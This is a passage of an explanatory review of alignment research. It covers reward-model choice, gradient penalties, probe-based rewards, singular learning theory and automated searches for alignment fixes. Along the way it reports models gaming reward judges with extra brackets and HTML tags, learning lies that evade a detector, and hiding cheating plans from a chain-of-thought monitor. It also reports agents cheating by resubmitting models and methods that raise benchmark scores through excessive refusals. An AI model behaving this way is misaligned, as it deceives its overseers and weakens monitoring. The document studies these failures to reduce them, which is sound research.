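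The best reward model also depends on the language model being trained, because language models write different responses, and a reward model's scores can separate one model's responses well and another's badly. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models and found that the best reward model differed between language models. One reward model's scores had the highest variance for every language model. Training with it raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate, so the gold score didn't rise correspondingly.

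A developer choosing a reward model should therefore sample several responses per prompt from the model they plan to train. They can put each reward model's scores on a common scale, compare how far apart the scores are for those responses, and have a trusted judge check the rankings. A public leaderboard can't replace this test because it measures accuracy on other models' responses. Best-of-$n$ sampling depends only on the ranking, not the size of the score differences, so a reward model that works well there may still be a poor choice for RL. High variance in the scores doesn't prevent reward hacking, because it also speeds up learning from the reward model's mistakes.

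### Penalising sharp maxima

A reward maximum is flat if small changes to the model's weights hardly lower the reward, and sharp if they lower it a lot. Flatness can be useful at the end of training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that reward hacking often leads to sharp maxima.

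Their argument assumes that responses with similar meanings have similar true rewards. So if adding a few brackets to a wrong answer sharply raises its score, the score must be mistaken. They prove that the more often a model produces pairs of similar responses with very different scores, the larger the reward model's error on its responses must be. They also show, for a simplified model with continuous outputs, that a flatter maximum lowers the upper bound they can prove on how often such pairs occur. Training that prefers flat maxima should therefore keep the model producing responses that the reward model scores more accurately.

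Their method subtracts a penalty on the size of the gradient. If $J$ is the expected score and $g = \nabla J$, the new objective is $J - \gamma \lVert g \rVert^2$. Computing the penalty's gradient exactly would need second derivatives, so they estimate it from two ordinary gradients:

$$\nabla \lVert g \rVert^2 \approx \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\big(g(\theta + \varepsilon\, g(\theta)) - g(\theta)\big).$$

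The optimiser takes a small trial step along the gradient and measures how much the gradient changes, similar to the trial step that logits-SAM adds to DPO. It uses the same sampled responses to compute the gradient before and after the step. In one experiment, the trial step lengthened each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

The table compares the penalty with the usual KL penalty on Qwen 2.5 models. The first column gives win rates for a 3-billion-parameter model on general instructions. The other columns give accuracy on school maths problems for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its rewards came either from a program that checks the answer and its format or from a small language model acting as judge.

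| Training | Instructions | Maths, program | Maths, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| RL with no penalty | 44.2% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| RL with KL penalty | 52.8% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| RL with gradient penalty | 59.2% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, RL against the judge almost destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems. In this kind of run, Ackermann and colleagues saw models add excessive brackets and new HTML tags that caused the judge to misgrade their answers, even though it was given the correct ones. The gradient grew as the reward hacking began, so its size may be a useful warning sign.

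They found further support in reference resets, an existing technique that periodically replaces the KL penalty's reference model with the current one. In the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, each round multiplies the probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ again, so four rounds would ideally give the same result as one round with $\beta$ divided by four. Yet no fixed $\beta$ matched the resets in their summarisation test with Pythia 1B, where resets raised the win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent. After the reward levelled off in each round, the gradient, the sharpness and the reward model's error fell together. However, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did about equally well without resets.

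These results cover models of at most 3 billion parameters, and in the instruction test the same AI model supplied the training preferences and judged the win rates. The larger worry for alignment is a reward error that doesn't depend on small details of a response. For example, a reward model that prefers flattery in any wording could have a broad, flat maximum in the wrong place. Ackermann and colleagues saw no such case, but they acknowledge that if one occurred, the penalty could encourage hacking and a small gradient would be falsely reassuring.

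### Using a model's own features as the reward

Another way to get a more accurate reward is to use information that the model already represents. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards*, a Goodfire study, to reduce false claims in long answers by Gemma 3 12B. Checking each claim with a strong language model and a web search is expensive, so they used this method to label only a limited set of examples, then trained probes to predict the labels.

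Gemma answered about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the checkable claims in the answers and searched the web to see whether they were supported. One probe learned to locate claims from Gemma's activations, and another learned to predict which claims were false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma gets a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct it. Gemini also graded examples of these responses, and two more probes learned to predict whether a retraction or a correction had dealt with the error.

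During RL, the model being trained writes the retraction or correction, and a frozen copy of the original Gemma then reads the text. The probes run on the frozen copy's activations. The reward is the product of three scores:

$$r = \text{legibility} \times \text{relevance} \times \text{probe score}.$$

The original Gemma judges the first two in words, and an unreadable or irrelevant response gets little reward even if the probe scores it highly. Training also keeps the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60 to 40, because retracting a claim is easier than correcting it and the model might otherwise make too few corrections.

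The complete system reduced false claims by 58 per cent. Only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims before any fixes. Another 13 came from fixing the claims that the probes flagged, using the best of 32 attempts. The remaining 35 came from inserting the fixes into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful. Much of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes while the model is in use. The same monitoring and inserted fixes reduced the untrained model's false claims by roughly 31 per cent.

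The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before, so it hadn't improved by saying less, and it scored similarly on standard benchmarks. Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for checking everything with Gemini. But the probes caught only 56 per cent of the trained model's false claims, and the model handled 42 per cent of those badly. Gemini also supplied the training labels and the final grades, although Prasad and colleagues audited them by hand.

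### Whether training on a monitor spoils it

Many researchers object to training on probes because probes are also useful for monitoring a deployed model. A model rewarded for a low score on a lie detector might become honest, or it might learn to lie in ways the detector misses, which would leave developers falsely reassured. This risk is greater in RL than in DPO with reward shaping, where the concept scores are fixed before training and the model can't search for new responses that fool the probe.

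A model could defeat a probe by changing its own activations or by writing text that the probe misjudges. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model stops only the first method from earning reward. Prasad and colleagues combine the frozen copy with the scores for legibility and relevance. They argue that under these conditions learning to correct errors was easier than fooling the probes, but that this could change with more optimisation. A simple probe on features learned in pretraining is also less able to fit accidental patterns than a full reward model.

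Their results support this for the training they did. Gemini's grades improved along with the probe scores, which wouldn't happen if the model had only learned to raise the probe scores. The reward probes also chose equally good fixes when run on the trained model's activations, though that comparison used a single training seed.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, obtained mixed results with a probe that detects lies. They used the probe to label training data, with a reward of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a detected lie. If the probe catches a share $t$ of lies, the average reward for a lie is $2 - 3t$, so lying at random earns more than telling the truth only when $t$ is below one third. But a model that finds a kind of lie the probe always misses receives 2 each time it tells one. RL searches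 for such responses, and in some runs it produced models that lied in most of their answers and evaded the detector.

With a sufficiently accurate detector or a strong enough KL penalty, RL produced honest models. DPO, which doesn't explore, was also much safer at realistic levels of detector accuracy. Cundy and Gleave, too, applied the detector to the original model's activations, so using a frozen copy is not enough by itself. However, the incentives differed, because they simulated judges who prefer a lie they don't notice, while the probes in *Features as Rewards* imitated a grader whose task was to find errors.

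Evidence from other monitors, cited by Cundy and Gleave, is also mixed. Papadatos and Freedman reduced flattery by using a probe in best-of-$n$ sampling. But when Baker and colleagues penalised a reasoning model for stating plans to cheat, the model changed its chain of thought to avoid setting off the monitor.

OpenAI tries to hide chains of thought from the automated graders that set rewards during RL, so that training is less likely to teach the model to disguise its reasoning. OpenAI discovered that graders had accidentally seen this text in some runs, but its analysis found little cause for concern in those incidents. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with that analysis. OpenAI still expects that enough reward pressure on the reasoning would make it less informative. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)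 reports that the company tests how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before deployment.

Developers who use probes as rewards can apply the same separation by keeping some probes out of the model's training entirely. These held-out probes should be trained on different data, and preferably on different layers, since similar probes may misjudge the same text. If the training probe's score rises while neither the held-out probes' scores nor the results of a sample of human checks improve, the developer should stop the run.

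## Theory and trial and error as sources of interventions

Razin and colleagues derived their similarity score from the mathematics of a DPO step, then used it to filter preference data. Kutasov and colleagues found that stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail, but they don't know which features of the stories mattered. Both approaches have produced useful interventions, so developers have to decide how much effort to put into theory and how much into testing many candidates.

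The most developed theoretical proposal for alignment uses singular learning theory (SLT), a mathematical account of Bayesian learning that Watanabe set out in 2009. Training data usually fit more than one rule, and SLT predicts which one a Bayesian learner will prefer.

### Loss and complexity

A network's weights can often change without affecting its output. For example, if a neuron always outputs zero, the weights applied to its output make no difference. SLT measures this freedom with the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$. Near a solution, the weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's occupy a volume roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. Halving $\varepsilon$ divides this volume by about a thousand if $\lambda$ is 10, and by about a trillion if $\lambda$ is 40. SLT treats a solution with a lower $\lambda$ as simpler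 because it leaves the weights more freedom.

If the loss rises with the square of the distance in every direction, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights. A direction in which the loss rises only with the fourth power adds a quarter to $\lambda$ instead of a half, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every weight setting and updates these probabilities on $n$ training samples. The region around a solution ends up with a probability proportional to $e^{-F}$, where $F$ is called the free energy. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give the standard formula, which without its smaller terms is

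$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n.$$

$L$ is the solution's average loss. Learning favors the solution with the lower free energy, so there is a tradeoff between accuracy and simplicity. Accuracy matters more as the amount of data grows.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.101 and a $\lambda$ of 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.100 and a $\lambda$ of 40. A's free energy $F$ minus B's is $0.001n - 30\log n$. With 100,000 samples this is about −245, so A is more probable despite its higher loss. With a million samples it is about +586, so B is more probable. The two are equally probable at about 386,000 samples. The switch is abrupt because the probabilities depend exponentially on $F$. At 370,000 samples A is about two million times as probable as B, and at 400,000 B is about 450,000 times as probable as A.

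When two solutions have the same loss, only the $\lambda$ term separates them, and the learner selects the simpler one regardless of the amount of data. This case matters most for alignment, because a model that flatters only poets and one that flatters everyone can fit the same data equally well. Training should favour whichever solution is easier to reach or specify, as in the efficiency argument about broad misalignment, and that may not be the solution the developer wants.

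### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Gradient descent follows a single path from the initial weights rather than comparing all possible settings. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that SLT is exact for Bayesian learning but doesn't directly cover stochastic gradient descent, the noisy version that developers use. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, accepts this gap. His approach is to make predictions for the Bayesian case and test them on ordinarily trained networks. Wang and Murfet cite some evidence that gradient descent tends to find the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour, but they call this a hypothesis.

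The gap is probably wider in post-training. Fine-tuning starts from particular weights and may stop long before reaching the solution with the lowest free energy. In RL, the data also change as the model changes, whereas the formula assumes independent samples from a fixed source. We therefore can't read the figure of 386,000 samples as a number of fine-tuning examples.

Measuring $\lambda$ in a large model is also difficult. Researchers usually add noise to the weights while pulling them back towards their trained values, then measure how much the loss rises on average. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) found that the standard settings moved the weights of Pythia-1B by several times their own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, it determined the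 estimate almost entirely.

One study developed a more careful measurement and tested it on bracket matching, where the model must predict the right closing bracket. The researchers first used interventions to identify which of the model's 144 components do this, then followed all of them through 154 training checkpoints. Changes in a simple measure of the loss's curvature correlated with changes in a component's causal importance (median correlation 0.51), but mostly because of a trend shared across the whole model. A measure closer to $\lambda$ was more specific to each component, though it didn't track the growth of components already in the bracket circuit. It is therefore still unclear how much a developer can learn from these estimates about a particular mechanism in a large model.

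### Choosing data by its effect on internal structure

To use SLT as a training tool, a developer needs to know how the data affect a model's internal structure. A susceptibility measures this. Let $\phi$ be the rise in overall loss when noise changes the weights of just one component, such as an attention head (a part of the network that moves information between tokens). Let $\ell_x$ be the loss on one training example. The example's susceptibility for that component is

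$$\chi_x = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell_x - L\big],$$

where the covariance is over noisy weight settings near the trained model. Suppose that the settings with the highest overall loss raise the loss on $x$ even more than average. Giving $x$ more weight in the data makes those settings less likely, so the average $\phi$ falls and $\chi_x$ is negative. Researchers can estimate all of this without retraining the model. Influence functions also predict the effect of reweighting an example, but usually on the model's predictions instead of its internal structure.

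Wang and Murfet propose reversing the calculation, a method they call patterning. The developer chooses a change in internal structure and solves for the smallest change in the data that should produce it. Suppose a structure has susceptibilities of 3 and 4 to the weights of two groups of examples, and the developer wants to move the structure by 0.5. The smallest adjustment raises the two weights by 0.06 and 0.08, because $3 \times 0.06 + 4 \times 0.08 = 0.5$. If patterning worked reliably on large models, it would pass the hardest of Biderman and colleagues' tests, designing training that produces chosen properties.

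The first experiments used a language model with 3 million parameters. *Structural Inference* (2025) had used susceptibilities to find its induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continue repeated text. After "the cat" has appeared once, these heads help the model predict "cat" when "the" appears again. Wang and Murfet selected the tokens most strongly linked to this circuit and retrained the model with different weights on them. Giving these tokens no weight almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, while giving them two or four times the normal weight made it form sooner.

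A second experiment is closer to the alignment problem. Small transformers learned to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly nested, but the training set left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by only counting the brackets. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in models that had learned each rule and used the measurements to design two sets of extra examples. They then trained 100 models on each version of the data and tested them on the strings left out of training, where only the nesting rule gives the right answer.

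| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With extra strings chosen to favour counting | 0.4% |
| With extra strings chosen to favour nesting | 49.7% |

The extra strings changed which rule the models learned, even though both rules classify all of these strings the same way. The usual remedy is to add examples that separate the two rules, so this method would be valuable when a developer can't write such examples. But in the third result, the extra strings were meant to make counting more complex, and they instead lowered $\lambda$ for both rules, with a larger drop for nesting. The method also needed trained models that already followed each rule. For deception, a developer would need an honest model and a deceptive one, and would need to know which was which.

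According to Ji, Wang and Sun, researchers have since applied related measurements to Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) comes closest to changing a post-training run. It deals with reward models that learn surface cues, features that happen to predict the preferred response in the training data. It uses susceptibilities to calculate a weight for each preference pair, then retrains the reward model on the reweighted data. This changes one part of post-training, but the pipeline ends there, and no one seems to have published a case of using susceptibilities to choose the data for an assistant's own SFT or RL.

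### The case for a broader theory

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) argues that a more general theory of training is emerging, which it calls learning mechanics by analogy with physics. The theory would predict average quantities such as a model's loss from a description of the training process, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. The paper's evidence includes simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly, limiting cases such as infinitely wide networks, and scaling laws that relate performance to compute. It also cites progress in understanding hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and similarities in what different models learn.

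They are optimistic partly because researchers can measure every weight, activation and gradient in a network and know the update rule exactly. The difficulty is that the parts interact in complicated ways.

Simon and colleagues say theory already helps developers divide compute between model size and data, and reuse hyperparameters from small models in larger ones. It has also inspired some optimisers and data attribution methods. Their goals for the theory include better tools for designing datasets and firm foundations for AI safety. They acknowledge that theory currently plays little role in everyday practice.

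A reviewer found the paper a useful overview but was unconvinced by its main claim. In the reviewer's view, learning mechanics has mostly produced more theory that explains known results. The main exception is the rules for scaling hyperparameters, which engineers could also have found by experiment or with simple toy models. The reviewer adds that learning mechanics isn't meant to identify the algorithm inside any particular network, so it couldn't be used to audit one rigorously.

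This criticism seems fair for alignment. Apart from data attribution, none of the existing uses helps a developer choose what a model will learn from its post-training data. The criticism applies less to theories of a single failure, such as the one behind CHES filtering.

### Automated search against benchmarks

Trial and error is becoming much easier because AI agents can now run the experiments. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, used agents to search for training methods that reduce ten alignment failures. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one described its proposed method in a short paper before seeing any results, used the method to train a small open model for about 30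 minutes on one GPU, and shared the score with the others.

The agents couldn't train on benchmark data or imitate a stronger model. Each failure had three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 scored 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

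| Failure | Gap closed | Model used in the search | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B |
| Deception | 82% | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Phi 3.8B | Olmo 7B |
| Social bias | 60% | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Phi 3.8B | Phi 14B |
| Power seeking | 41% | Llama 3B | Phi 14B |
| Hallucination | 40% | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
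| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B |

The best method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then reran a leading method for each failure on the larger model in the last column, and the improvement persisted in all ten cases. Most of the methods also did well in Petri, an audit in which another AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour.

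In a separate early test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. Training on its best dataset, which had around 2,400 examples, produced a Petri alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. The unfinished version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix.

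### The human comparison

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception, and human researchers closed 20 per cent.

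These figures are weak evidence about whether humans or agents have better ideas, because the humans submitted their proposals without seeing any results and couldn't revise them, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat the figures as a direct comparison, and they suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

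Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. But every run began with a survey of published work, so even the agents without such an idea were building on human research.

### Which ideas the search found

Most of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed combined familiar techniques. SFT was the main technique in 56 per cent and preference training in 28 per cent. About three quarters used responses from the model being trained, and 63 per cent included something to preserve its existing abilities, such as a KL penalty or ordinary instruction data. RL was rare, partly because it didn't fit into a 30-minute run.

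For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with different restrictions. Methods limited to SFT closed at most 6.0 per cent of the gap. Allowing self-distillation, in which the model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a copy of itself, raised this to 18.7 per cent. With no restrictions, the figure was 26.4 per cent. The best method steered the copy's activations away from a sycophantic direction and then trained the model to imitate the copy. Because this method steers only the copy, the model being trained can't compensate for the steering as Drake and Eberstadt's did. They ran each restricted search only once, so the exact differences are uncertain.

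The best methods for reducing deception also drew on earlier findings. The best human method and the best automated one both trained the model to stand by its honest answers under pressure. The human researcher avoided DPO because of Razin and colleagues' evidence that it can make good responses less likely. The agent's method used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement was true, such as one naming Canberra as the capital of Australia and one naming Sydney. This taught the model to correct false statements without contradicting everything the user said.

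### What a benchmark search can miss

Agents that optimize for a single benchmark can find methods that score well on it but work poorly elsewhere. When Chen and colleagues scored agents on only one prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0 per cent on a second and widened it by 11.9 per cent on a third. On jailbreaks, agents could raise their scores by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. Many of the highest-scoring methods failed a separate check for excessive refusals.

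The checks on general ability were fairly loose. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the methods still passed because the tests were too small for those drops to count as significant. Agents also cheated in 2.4 per cent of attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance, though none of the reported methods came from cheating.

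Failures that nobody knows how to measure are a harder problem. Before Betley and colleagues published their results, a developer fine-tuning a model on insecure code had little reason to test whether it would praise dictators, so a search against existing benchmarks could have missed that behavior. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each test too slow for a search that depends on hundreds of attempts. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether their improvements survive extensive RL on other tasks.

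Theory could help here if it predicted how a model will generalise before anyone has written a test for the behaviour. SLT can't yet do this for a deployed assistant, and patterning has so far required researchers to know which outcomes they were choosing between. Tools that look for unexpected patterns in the data, such as Bhalla and colleagues' pipeline, are currently a more practical way to find new failures. Once a developer has turned such a finding into several different tests, automated search is an easy way to look for a remedy.
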